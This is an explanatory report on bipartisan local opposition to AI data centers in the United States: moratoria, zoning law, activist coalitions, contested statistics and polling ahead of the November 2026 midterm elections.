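# Bipartisan opposition to data centers and the 2026 US midterm elections

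## Data centers, local approval and the situation in early 2026

Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of servers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, spread across the United States in 2025 and became an issue in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Republican and Democratic residents took part, many of them in rural areas where technology companies had never built. They objected to the centers' electricity and water use, the noise, the tax breaks and the secrecy around the deals. Local governments responded mostly with moratoria, which are temporary legal halts on approvals or construction, usually while officials write new rules.

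Large computing facilities date back to the 1940s but have recently grown in size, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research group in New York State. Very large data centers are called hyperscale, and their size is usually measured by how much electricity they can draw. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a legal survey of local pauses on data centers and energy projects, sets the hyperscale threshold at 100 megawatts. Montgomery County, Maryland, classifies a data center as large starting at 25 megawatts, S&P Global reported.

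The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 1.2 kilowatts. One megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) therefore supplies roughly 800 households, and one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) roughly 800,000. "Project West", a campus that a developer proposed for Troup County, Georgia, would need nearly 600 megawatts, enough for about 480,000 households. Developers quote the most a site could draw, so household equivalents based on their figures run somewhat high. Meta's campus in rural Louisiana will use as much energy as New Orleans once it is complete, according to Tech Policy Press.

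According to Bommarito, a single hyperscale data center building can cover 250,000 square feet, use up to 50 times as much electricity per square foot as an ordinary commercial building, and make 75 to 85 decibels of continuous noise outside, yet employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers. Most older zoning codes have no category for buildings with this combination of size, power use, noise and low employment. Local governments cite this gap more often than any other reason when they adopt a moratorium.

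### Who decides what

A developer who wants to build a data center on land where the local code does not allow one asks the township, city or county for a rezoning, which changes the permitted uses of that land. Elected officials usually decide after a public hearing, where residents have most of their leverage. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told Mathur and Sharma (2026) that local governments are "the only ones who can turn down a data center project" (*Data centers are expensive, unpopular*).

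Some projects need state environmental permits as well as local approval, and developers can sometimes avoid a rezoning vote. In Henrico County, Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal in November 2024 and returned three months later with a smaller building on a part of the same site that needed no rezoning. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, includes this case.

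States vary widely in how much zoning power they delegate to local governments. Cities and townships in Ohio and Michigan have adopted moratoria freely. In Virginia, the state with the most data centers, the state supreme court ruled in 1975 that counties cannot freeze development applications. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully adopt a moratorium and instead changed its code to require a special exception for each new data center. Bommarito found no local moratoria in Virginia, although Data Center Watch had counted 42 activist groups there by March 2025. Counts of moratoria therefore miss some of the places where opposition is strongest. West Virginia's legislature went further in 2025 and barred cities and counties from enforcing any local law on data centers.

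Electricity rates are a separate matter, decided by state public service commissions. These commissions regulate utilities, and in some states voters elect their members. They decide how much of the cost of new power plants and lines utility customers pay. Michigan's commission, for example, approved special terms for one utility's customers above 100 megawatts, who must sign 15-year contracts, pay for at least 80 percent of the demand they contract for, and pay a fee if they leave early. Some commissions also control where large users may connect to the grid, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.

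State legislatures set the tax breaks for data centers, the most important of which exempts owners from sales tax on equipment such as servers. By the spring of 2026, Virginia's exemption had reached about $1.9 billion, Mathur and Sharma reported, and the state senate had proposed a budget that would end it.

President Donald Trump ordered faster federal permitting for data centers in July 2025. But local authorities make most of the permitting decisions, so even a supportive White House has limited control over local delays, according to Data Center Watch. In December 2025, Trump signed a second order calling for a federal AI law that would override conflicting state laws. Under that order, the drafters may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

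### How a local moratorium works

A moratorium starts with a vote of the local governing body. In Lysander, New York, more than 350 residents came to the town board's regular monthly meeting in May 2026 to oppose a 300-megawatt project, and the board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium, the Rockefeller Institute reported. Most states require a full ordinance, with public notice and a hearing, while Georgia's courts accept a simple resolution. The measure normally identifies a problem and commits the government to a study, and courts have held moratoria invalid when the government did no work on new rules during the pause.

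Officials stop processing applications once a moratorium takes effect. Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that the moratorium in Edmond, Oklahoma, bars the city from accepting rezoning and building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center.

Moratoria most commonly last six months or one year. Bommarito found a median of 365 days among 154 moratoria that state a length. Some are much longer. Huron County, Michigan, approved a three-year moratorium in May 2026, News From The States reported. Some states cap the length. California allows 45 days at first and two years in total. The US Supreme Court has set no fixed limit. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, a 2002 case about building around Lake Tahoe, it upheld pauses totaling 32 months but suggested that judges should be skeptical of anything over a year.

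It is often unclear from a moratorium's text which projects are exempt. Of 348 moratoria that Bommarito read (a few of them on solar farms or batteries), 77 percent contained no exemptions and 59 percent did not define the use they prohibited. Some exempt smaller sites, such as those below 25 megawatts in Montgomery County. Developers who already hold permits may have "vested rights", a legal claim to finish what they began under the old rules. One such dispute reached court in Chatham County, North Carolina, where a developer says it spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county confirmed in writing that its zoning allowed data centers, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale.

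Many moratoriums expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the new rules are ready. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, when it adopted a zoning district for technology projects. Others are extended. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a 100-day moratorium in July 2025 and has extended it several times. Some end because of lawsuits. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium two weeks after adopting it, because a developer had sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning power. The developer later dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees.

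A ban requires a permanent change to the zoning code. In October 2024, Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from its list of permitted uses, which ended a $1.5 billion project. Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Constitution does not automatically require the government to compensate landowners for a temporary halt, but it does require compensation for a permanent rule that destroys all of a property's economic value. A ban on data centers alone would rarely do that, since the owner could still build something else. For a local board facing its first hyperscale proposal, a moratorium is quicker and safer than a ban. It also commits the board to little, because the rules that follow may well allow the project.

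### Counts of local moratoria in February 2026

No public agency keeps a register of moratoria, so every national figure comes from a private count with its own definition. The count closest to February 2026 is in *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, from the energy and climate news site Heatmap. As of January, Heatmap had recorded more than 60 towns, cities and counties with "some form of moratorium or restrictive ordinance", which includes permanent restrictions as well as pauses.

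Bommarito's inventory, which runs to April 2026, is a rough check on Heatmap's count. Of its 213 dated entries, 83 are from before 2026 and 130 are from the first four months of the year. It is looser than Heatmap's count in that it includes some moratoria that officials had only proposed, and about 15 of its 222 total entries do not mention data centers. Still, the two sources roughly agree that there were several dozen moratoria at the start of the year. The total was then growing by around 30 a month, so it was probably above 100 at the end of February. Michigan alone had at least 19 early that month, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. Late in the month, Denver's mayor announced a pause in the city, Gizmodo's *Denver Announces Data Center Moratorium as Opposition Picks Up Steam* reported.

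No state had adopted a moratorium on data centers by early 2026. Republicans had backed or led moratorium bills in at least half a dozen states, including Oklahoma, Georgia and Virginia (Spotlight PA, 2026). Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, had tracked more than 10 new state proposals in one month, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* reported that MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, had counted more than 300 data center bills of all kinds in 30 states by February, compared with fewer than 200 in all of 2025.

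Later counts varied widely, partly because they used different definitions. In July the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified 54 local moratoria. In August the National League of Cities, which represents local governments, found 76 places that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) described that figure as likely too low. Heatmap's tally of local laws banning or restricting data centers stood above 530 that month, according to the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*. The two lowest figures are hard to reconcile with Bommarito's list and probably reflect incomplete searching. Growth can be measured only by comparing figures from the same source. Heatmap's tally rose from about 60 to over 530 in roughly seven months.

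### Projects "stalled or blocked"

Local opposition can also stop data centers without a moratorium. Data Center Watch, run by the AI firm 10a Labs, tries to measure this wider effect. Its *Q1 2026* summary reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. Data Center Watch's total for all of 2025 was at least 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

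News reports, such as Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, often describe the 75 projects as "stalled or blocked". "Stalled" here covers what Data Center Watch calls delayed. Its first report defines a project as blocked if authorities permanently reject it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. A project is delayed if its original timetable has been disrupted but the developer is still seeking approval. A longer review, a temporary denial, a lawsuit or a redesign to satisfy the neighbors counts as a delay. Many delayed projects will get built. Powhatan County, Virginia, postponed a decision on a $3 billion data center in July 2024 and approved it that October, but the project was still listed as delayed the following March.

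Listing a project as "blocked" can overstate the result. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona in May 2024, then announced a similar one nearby in August with the local mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new site as a new project, so the first one stayed on its blocked list and accounted for $14 billion of the $18 billion total.

The public summary for early 2026 does not separate the 75 projects into canceled and delayed, and 10a Labs sells the project-level data. Fortune reported that more than 20 projects were canceled in the quarter. If those are among the 75, a little over a quarter were canceled and the rest were delayed.

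Data centers are also often late for reasons unrelated to local opposition. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centers due to open in 2026 to be late, and *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) listed power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition as the causes. Data Center Watch itself warned in its first report that blaming opposition alone is an oversimplification. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gave a far smaller estimate of the capacity held up, 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. The 2.3-gigawatt figure covers only formal bans and leaves out proposals that developers withdrew under pressure. Some moratoria also cover places where developers had little interest in building. Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025 although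 a county supervisor told Heatmap that developers had shown hardly any interest there. The $130 billion is best read as the value of projects involved in local disputes, most of which were still active.

### The offices at stake on 3 November 2026

Voters were to elect all 435 members of the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, 36 governors and most state legislators. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Many places also had local offices or data center measures on the ballot.

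Congress could override local rules, or halt construction nationwide as Senator Bernie Sanders proposed. State offices mattered more directly, because legislatures control the sales-tax exemptions and can expand or remove local zoning power, and governors can block or impose a statewide moratorium. Before the election, Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium that the legislature had passed. New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centers above 20 megawatts. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul in July ordered a narrower moratorium for those above 50 megawatts, which was the first statewide moratorium in the country.

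If several prominent supporters of data centers lost their elections, more officeholders would probably take up moratoria and audits, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and the resulting slowdown could hurt technology companies that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption of rapid growth.

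## Why local opposition crossed party lines

People who live near a proposed data center often have only a few weeks to stop it, and they have to work with whoever else lives nearby. That probably explains more of the cross-party opposition than any change in what Republicans or Democrats believe. Neither party had a clear position for its voters to follow. Trump and Democratic governors such as Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania all backed the construction boom, and the issue was new enough, as Teirstein and Yoder point out, to have few political associations.

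### How a local fight unfolds

The developer first secures land, usually before the neighbors know what it is for. Local officials who hear of the plan may sign a nondisclosure agreement, which bars them from revealing the developer's identity or intentions. Residents then find out by accident. Rebecca Davis, a nurse in Tonganoxie, Kansas, learned of a 1,000-acre project when a county commissioner mentioned it offhandedly at a town hall, according to Flatland, a Kansas City news site. Residents of seven Michigan towns said they often first heard of a project through a rezoning request from a company nobody recognized, according to Reader Supported News' *Opposition to Data Centers*.

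The rezoning request leads to a public hearing, sometimes at short notice. "You find out days before the public hearing," Reigel, an opponent, complained in the Portland Press Herald. In Peculiar, Missouri, which ended a $1.5 billion project in 2024, the company behind the plan hid its identity but at first met residents, sometimes in their homes. When residents stayed opposed, it met only with the mayor and the town administrator, behind closed doors, according to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Residents responded by packing the town's public meetings.

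Residents who oppose a data center usually form a group. Chad Buck, a real estate developer who lives near Peculiar, Missouri, traveled with neighbors to look at Google's and Meta's data centers in Sarpy County, Nebraska. He posted pictures of what he called "a sea of power lines, infrastructure and substations" on the Facebook page Don't Dump Data on Peculiar, the Portland Press Herald reported. He also asked for advice from people who had fought data centers elsewhere, including Gina Burgess, who was trying to stop a Google project in Indiana. That October, Peculiar's six aldermen unanimously voted down the rezoning of land for a 500-acre campus. Iowa Public Radio's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns against lawmakers* (2026) lists the vote among the earliest documented grassroots defeats of a data center in the country.

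Data Center Watch describes the typical opposition group as a handful of people with no legal structure and little money, who organize on social media against a single project. They have influence because they are constituents of the officials who will vote on it. Data Center Watch counted 142 groups in 24 states in March 2025. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports 396 groups by the end of that year and 833 in 49 states by the end of March 2026. The first count covered only 28 states, so part of the early growth may come from a wider search.

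If the hearing goes badly, or looks likely to, the group turns to petitions, recalls and lawsuits. Residents of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, a Tulsa suburb of 20,000, tried all three within three months. In December 2025 the town's Christmas parade included a float of an ugly data center with blinding lights, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center rebellion is here, and it’s reshaping the political landscape* (2026). At the start of 2026 the city manager announced that Google was interested in 827 acres of nearby farmland. NBC News' *Oklahoma city council members welcomed a Google data center* (2026) reports that two weeks later residents brought papers to City Hall to recall the entire council, and that they had also filed a lawsuit.

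The council voted 6 to 1 in February to rezone the land anyway. At the end of March, the Protect Sand Springs Alliance delivered recall petitions against three of the six members who voted yes. "Right now I do think the deck is stacked against the citizens," its president, Kyle Schmidt, said in OK Energy Today's *Data center project leads to recall effort in Sand Springs* (2026). Some of the closest neighbors could not take part in a recall. Brian and Chandra Ingram, who built their house near the site and planned to grow old there, live just outside the city limits, the Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported.

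Opponents had some reason to think voting out officials who supported data centers would work. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project the next month. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported a proposed Amazon data center. Data Center Watch reported both cases.

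Both developers and opponents have gone to court. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners twice failed to pass a moratorium after a state lawmaker warned that they had no authority to do so, and developers sued the county twice, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, persuaded the state supreme court in August 2026 to suspend use of a new well for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex, while the case continues.

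Opposition sometimes starts before a formal decision. Sand Springs residents began their recall before the council had voted, and in early 2026 Data Center Watch found places where a rumor alone set off organized resistance before a developer had filed anything.

### The shared complaints

Opponents almost everywhere mention electricity bills, though whether data centers raise them is disputed. A study that Virginia's state government commissioned in 2024 found that residents could be paying up to $37 more a month by 2040, according to Shivaram (2026). Residents also ask who pays for the new power lines and substations. "It doesn't go to the developer," Lorraine McAvoy of Wake County, North Carolina, said of that cost. A developer later withdrew a 250-megawatt project in the area.

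Worries about water are strongest in dry places. *Polarized America united around one issue* (Weissert and Bryan, 2026) reports that the largest reservoir in New Mexico stood at 1.3 percent of capacity in August 2026. Oracle, the company behind Project Jupiter, says its closed-loop cooling will need little water. Residents often distrust such claims, and developers have sometimes given them reason to. In Hood County, a developer told The Texas Tribune that a number submitted to the local water district was wrong, and that three data centers together would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day.

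Some opponents object to data centers because they compete with farms for land. Both need large unbroken blocks of land, plenty of water and, for data centers especially, a strong power connection. *Farm-country data center foes fuel GOP insurgent challengers* (2026), a March report by Shin for Politico, gives these needs as the reason developers look to rural areas. Karen Dalton, who was challenging Representative Scott Perry in a Republican primary in Pennsylvania, told Politico that farmers there had trouble finding new land. Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation farmer near Murdock, Nebraska, told Weissert and Bryan that with so much ground disappearing each year, "our food source is in trouble".

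Noise and the loss of trees and open views matter most to people who live next to a data center. In Hilliard, Ohio, where Amazon is building beside a playground, Annie Cannelongo said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds* that she can now hear the highway from her house. Tax breaks also draw opposition from people who live farther away. Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, stopped granting new ones in May 2026, after an outside study estimated that the state had lost over $1 billion in revenue the previous year.

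Secrecy may do the most to unite the two parties. The Michigan residents gave varied reasons for their opposition, from home values to fear of AI, but they filled the meetings because the proposals were large, appeared suddenly and came with little information. People can object to a secret deal whatever they think of climate change, taxes or AI, even if they might have supported the project on fair terms.

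### Reasons on the right and on the left

Beyond the objections they share, the parties stress different concerns. Data Center Watch found in its first report that Republican officials often raised tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats often raised the environment and resource use. Its lead researcher, Miquel Vila, told Rogelberg a year later that Republicans also objected to the lack of transparency, the effect on property values and changes to a place's identity.

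Local control is probably the argument against data centers that fits most easily with older conservative principles. In December 2025, Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, objected to an earlier draft of federal legislation that he said would have overridden local zoning decisions on data centers. "It's a state and local issue," he said (Portuondo, 2025, *Data center boom creates political conundrum for the GOP*). Daniel Horowitz, a conservative columnist at Blaze Media, also objects on the grounds of rural heritage and digital privacy, and calls the buildings "surveillance centers" (Blaze Media, 2026).

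The right has its own reasons for distrusting large technology firms. When the conservative group Humans First took its current form in April 2026, it attacked the "Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" in its announcement, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. James Fishback, a far-right candidate for governor of Florida, told Politico that the Republican Party cared more about the seven largest technology companies than about Trump's own movement. Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's show *War Room*, objects on religious grounds. He argues that technology executives want to transcend human limits, and that this should trouble Christians because it places human invention above God's creation.

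Climate is one of the left's main objections. Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!*, a December 2025 letter to Congress from environmental and other advocacy groups, cites fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies, higher electricity prices and jobs lost to AI. Our Revolution, which supports Sanders's proposed national moratorium, says the fight is about whether "billion-dollar corporations get to reshape our communities without accountability".

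Many conservatives would agree with that last sentence. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that nobody can name the head of Exxon Mobil, whereas people know Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and many see them as villains. Air pollution from a nearby plant also concerns people in both parties. In the conservative town of Tyler, Texas, residents complained of living in a "gas cloud" from plants that power data centers. Kardal Coleman, who leads the Democratic Party in Dallas County, made much the same complaint but also cited the climate crisis and lost jobs.

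### Eastern Nebraska

The Nebraska opposition formed before any developer had announced a data center at the sites in question. In January 2026, documents shared at a private utility meeting described a Google proposal for a data center that could need more than three times as much power as Lincoln, the state capital, uses at its summer peak. The documents gave no location, but the energy developer Tenaska, a potential partner, had been acquiring options to buy farmland in the southeast of the state. Flatwater Free Press' *A Nebraska county just banned new data centers* describes how the news then spread.

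In late April, nearly 70 people came to the community center in Adams, Nebraska, a village of 500. Anna Wolken, an organizer, told them the first concern was water, which both the data center and the gas plant beside it would need. The board of neighboring Otoe County soon suspended data center permits for up to a year. On June 16, opponents filled a courtroom in Gage County for a four-hour planning meeting. When Janice Jacobsen of Adams asked who favored a moratorium, nearly everyone in the audience raised a hand, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Data centers are eyeing Nebraska. Here’s how counties are responding* (2026).

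Jayden Speed, whose family farms in Cass County, led Cass County Data Center Watch, a residents' campaign separate from the national research project. Speed told the Omaha television station KMTV that he wanted to protect farmland and natural resources. When the planning commission voted for a moratorium at the county fairgrounds on July 13, the room "burst into applause", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Cass County moves closer to moratorium on data centers* (2026). The county then adopted a 12-month pause.

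The people at these meetings do not usually campaign together. At the firehouse in Murdock, Nebraska, a village of about 275, conservative farmers sided with the state chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, Weissert and Bryan reported. Nebraskans had formed a similar alliance against Keystone XL, an oil pipeline that was to cross the state's farms and ranches. Jane Kleeb, who became chair of the state Democratic Party in 2016, helped lead that campaign. According to Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026), she and the country singer Willie Nelson, who played a concert against the pipeline in 2014, are now active against data centers.

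Asking for very little also helped the coalition win support from both parties. A county gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a one-year pause on projects that nobody has proposed yet. Nebraska had also just passed a law that forces counties to decide on some projects within a set time, which gave officials their own reason to pause and write rules first. Kiowa County Press' *Nebraska counties weigh data centers as public power debate grows* reported that more than a dozen counties had approved or advanced moratoria. John Hansen, president of the Nebraska Farmers Union, said in the article that many communities simply wanted more information. The coalition will face a harder test when a developer makes a specific offer.

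### Other alliances, and places with only one party

Virginia's opposition is older and has more professional staff. Residents' groups there joined the Sierra Club, the National Parks Conservation Association and the Piedmont Environmental Council to form the Data Center Reform Coalition, according to Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025). By 2025, the coalition was coordinating 41 organizations, including homeowner associations. In Hanover County, near Richmond, hundreds of people have protested. Jennifer Corpus, who organizes them, told Shivaram that it was "a unifying issue that we haven't really seen before in a long time".

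In southern New Mexico, Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water attorney whose family grows pecans, ran for the county commission as a Republican partly because of Project Jupiter. "It is not about blue vs. red," she said. She wanted much the same thing as the environmentalists who went to court over the well, though they were not formally working together.

A few people have switched or left parties over the issue. Davis, the Kansas nurse, now helps lead Citizens against Bluestem. She changed her registration from Democrat to Republican because of the project, according to Flatland. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in May that Rena Schroeder of Falls County, Texas, left the Republican Party over data centers and now calls herself an independent.

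Opposition to data centers is bipartisan nationally, but in many places the opponents at a given meeting come mostly from one party. Leon County, Texas, is deeply Republican, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that conservatives in such places needed no help from liberal groups. Coffee County, Tennessee, which Trump won by 55 points, adopted an 18-month moratorium while heavily Democratic Nashville was debating a similar measure. Teirstein and Yoder describe the backlash as separate fights happening at once, which seems right for most of the country.

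People who have fought one data center often advise opponents of the next. Evan Sutton, who runs the communications firm Firekit Campaigns, has helped opponents in different states find each other and sees a rare chance to "build new cross-partisan alliances".

### Humans First and the organized right

Humans First, the best-known conservative group in the movement, began as an attempt to unite left and right. In January 2026, two people from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, incorporated what became Humans First, and the center lent it money. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the group launched in March with a right-wing coalition led by Amy Kremer and a left-wing one led by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer.

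Kremer was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009. She later helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. In April 2026 Humans First became a purely conservative organization with Kremer as its chair, and began setting up the left-wing coalition as a separate group. Kremer gave a practical reason for the split: "They don't like Donald Trump, and there's no way I wanted Kamala Harris." She said activists have to trust the people they work with. Allen left the group, which he had helped found because he wanted it to stand outside the parties.

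Humans First then called a national day of protest against data centers for July 18. In June it had rallies planned in at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Three days before the event, it had protests planned in 37 states, with at least 18 rallies in Texas, according to Plautz's *The right rises against data centers* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reported a higher final count.

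Some of these protests were tiny. An observer from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, counted 12 to 15 people in Charles Town, West Virginia, most of them elderly and one wearing a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate. Just over 30 people attended the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. If 30 per site was typical, about 4,000 people protested nationwide that day. Two sites are too few for a reliable estimate, but the protests were probably more impressive for their geographic spread than for their size.

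Other conservatives question whether the group belongs on the right. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accuses it of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to set up its protests. The Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the "National" Day of Protests Against Data Centers* finds "no evidence" that it is conservative. Critics also point to its funding. The Center for AI Safety has received more than $10 million from Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that some on the right regard as left-wing. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Kremer answers that she is not for sale and had not heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier.

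The critics are right that Humans First did not begin as a grassroots group, so it is weak evidence of a spontaneous national movement among conservatives. But Humans First did not create the local opposition, which already existed. The Kenilworth protesters whom Transformer interviewed included Democrats and Republicans, and few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize them, learned about Kremer's role in the January 6 rally from a journalist. She wanted to stop a data center, and Humans First offered publicity.

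Kevin O'Leary, the investor behind a very large data center project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund the national groups opposing data centers. Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition is organic and that there is little evidence of Chinese interference.

### How many of the opposing officials were Republicans

For its first report, which covers May 2024 to March 2025, Data Center Watch reviewed the public statements of elected officials in districts where a developer was planning a data center above 50 megawatts. Of the officials who had opposed the projects, 55 percent were Republicans, a widely repeated figure, and 45 percent were Democrats.

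NewsNation's *Cities starting to push back against data centers* gave the figure as "55 percent of Republicans", which sounds as though more than half of all Republican officials were opposed. The report does not give that share. It also does not state how many officials the researchers counted, so readers cannot tell whether a ten-point gap is meaningful.

The larger problem is that the 55 percent figure, the Republican share of officials who spoke out against projects, doesn't account for how many offices each party held. Data Center Watch notes that most large projects are in Republican states, which have more Republican officials to begin with. If Republicans held two-thirds of the offices in the districts it studied, a 55 percent share would mean that a Republican official was about 40 percent less likely than a Democratic one to speak out. The rates would be equal only if Republicans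 held 55 percent of the offices. The statistic therefore supports the claim that many officials of both parties opposed data centers, but not the claim that Republicans were more opposed.

The vast majority of the Republicans in Congress whom Portuondo interviewed in December 2025 held that the country could not slow construction, mostly because of competition with China. Many of them still wanted local governments to be able to refuse a project. That position let a Republican member of Congress support both Trump's policy and angry residents back home, at least until the two conflicted over a specific site.

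### Where the unity broke down

Support for data centers also crosses party lines. At the Murdock firehouse, labor leaders argued against the farmers and the Sierra Club. Mike Gage, who heads the Nebraska AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, said that he worried about AI replacing workers but saw "a very big opportunity for some small communities" in construction and permanent jobs. His example, a data center across the river in Council Bluffs, Iowa, employs only about 60 people. Tim Burga, the president of the Ohio AFL-CIO, also praised the "good union jobs". Unions' considerable influence among Democrats is one reason few Democratic candidates had endorsed a moratorium by June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

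Data centers also divide rural landowners. Farmland around Murdock usually sells for about $10,000 an acre, residents told Weissert and Bryan, and developers sometimes offer four times as much. That would raise the price of a 160-acre field from $1.6 million to $6.4 million, at a time when diesel was expensive and soybean exports had fallen. Even Stroy, who fears for the food supply, admitted that $40,000 an acre "would be hard to turn down". Many of her neighbors accepted. Flatwater Free Press found that Tenaska's options in four Nebraska counties grew from about 2,600 acres to nearly 4,800 within a few months, while opponents were organizing. A rural moratorium protects some farmers from a neighbor's decision to sell but stops others from selling at far above the usual price, so farmers on both sides can claim to be defending property rights.

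Some residents want the business. At the Otoe County meeting, Jim Nemec said he understood the case for a pause but worried that the county was refusing things automatically. "Maybe we need to say 'yes' to a few things," he said.

The opponents also want different remedies. In June 2026 more than 520 organizations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, called for a nationwide halt to new hyperscale data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Humans First rejects a national moratorium and wants each community to be able to protect itself. The two camps therefore agree about a rezoning vote in Hanover County but disagree about a moratorium bill in Congress.

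Conservatives also disagree among themselves. Schroeder left the Republican Party because her precinct meeting rejected her proposal to ban data centers and told her to propose regulations instead. In June, the state convention adopted a regulatory plank that calls for developers to disclose and pay for the infrastructure they need. Sid Miller, Texas's Republican agriculture commissioner, suggested using tax incentives to steer data centers away from farmland, which would not satisfy neighbors who object to the tax breaks.

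Ordinary political distrust is another obstacle to cooperation. Before the Kenilworth protest, some progressives wrote to Spaziani that they were afraid of supporting a group that stood for things they vehemently opposed. She dismissed the concern, and the protest went ahead. Such concerns may be harder to dismiss in a national campaign. Beauchamp remembers the fight over fracking, which extracts gas by injecting water into rock at high pressure. Many New York Republicans were worried about it at first, but after the state banned it in 2014, industry lobbyists and Republican politicians recast the opposition as an environmentalist attack on workers. Only five states have a ban today. Megan Mullin, a public policy professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Teirstein and Yoder that partisanship tends to "overwhelm everything else" once an issue attracts wide political attention.

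Opposition to data centers may stay bipartisan longer than opposition to fracking did, because the industry's allies include prominent Democrats and its opponents include some of Trump's most loyal supporters. But most of the agreement so far is about rejecting particular projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a law.

### "Not in my backyard"

Critics describe much of this opposition as "not in my backyard" politics, or NIMBYism, in which people accept something in general but not near their homes. Data Center Watch calls data centers the new focus of NIMBY opposition, after factories and warehouses. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, told Politico that Republicans who want to slow construction should ask themselves whether they really believe in free markets. Elias Wachtel, an editor at The Atlantic, argued in an essay quoted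 by Gizmodo that most complaints inflate the costs and ignore real benefits, and that saying no isn't always good policy even if it is good politics.

The label fits some of the opposition. Corpus said of her neighbors in both parties that "you just don't want it", and many groups disband or go quiet when the project they oppose stalls or ends. It fits less well for people like Burgess, who help towns far from their own, and does not fit organizations that want to stop hyperscale data centers everywhere.

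Organizers usually answer that a community should have a say in what it has to live with. Ken Winston, the Nebraska Sierra Club's attorney, accepts that data centers are "going to happen somewhere" but thinks places that do not want them should be able to refuse. Wynee Benedict, who spoke in favor of the pause in Otoe County, wanted rules in place before a developer arrived so that the county would not have to "play catch up". This argument is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy but a weaker one to the problem of where data centers should go. If every county has a veto, developers will tend to build where residents are least organized or most in need of money, and those may not be the places with the most water or the strongest grid.

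## What opinion polls before the election showed about party and opposition

Polls in 2026 found that opposition to nearby data centers extended far beyond the people who came to hearings. In a survey on March 2–18, Gallup asked for the first time whether people favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 48 percent were strongly opposed, 23 percent were somewhat opposed, and 27 percent were in favor. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, a figure that has never passed 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

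In April, Gallup asked members of a web panel why they supported or opposed data centers. Half of the opponents mentioned the centers' use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Only about a fifth mentioned economic costs, a category that includes higher utility bills, even though bills come up at almost every local hearing. Among supporters, 55 percent mentioned jobs.

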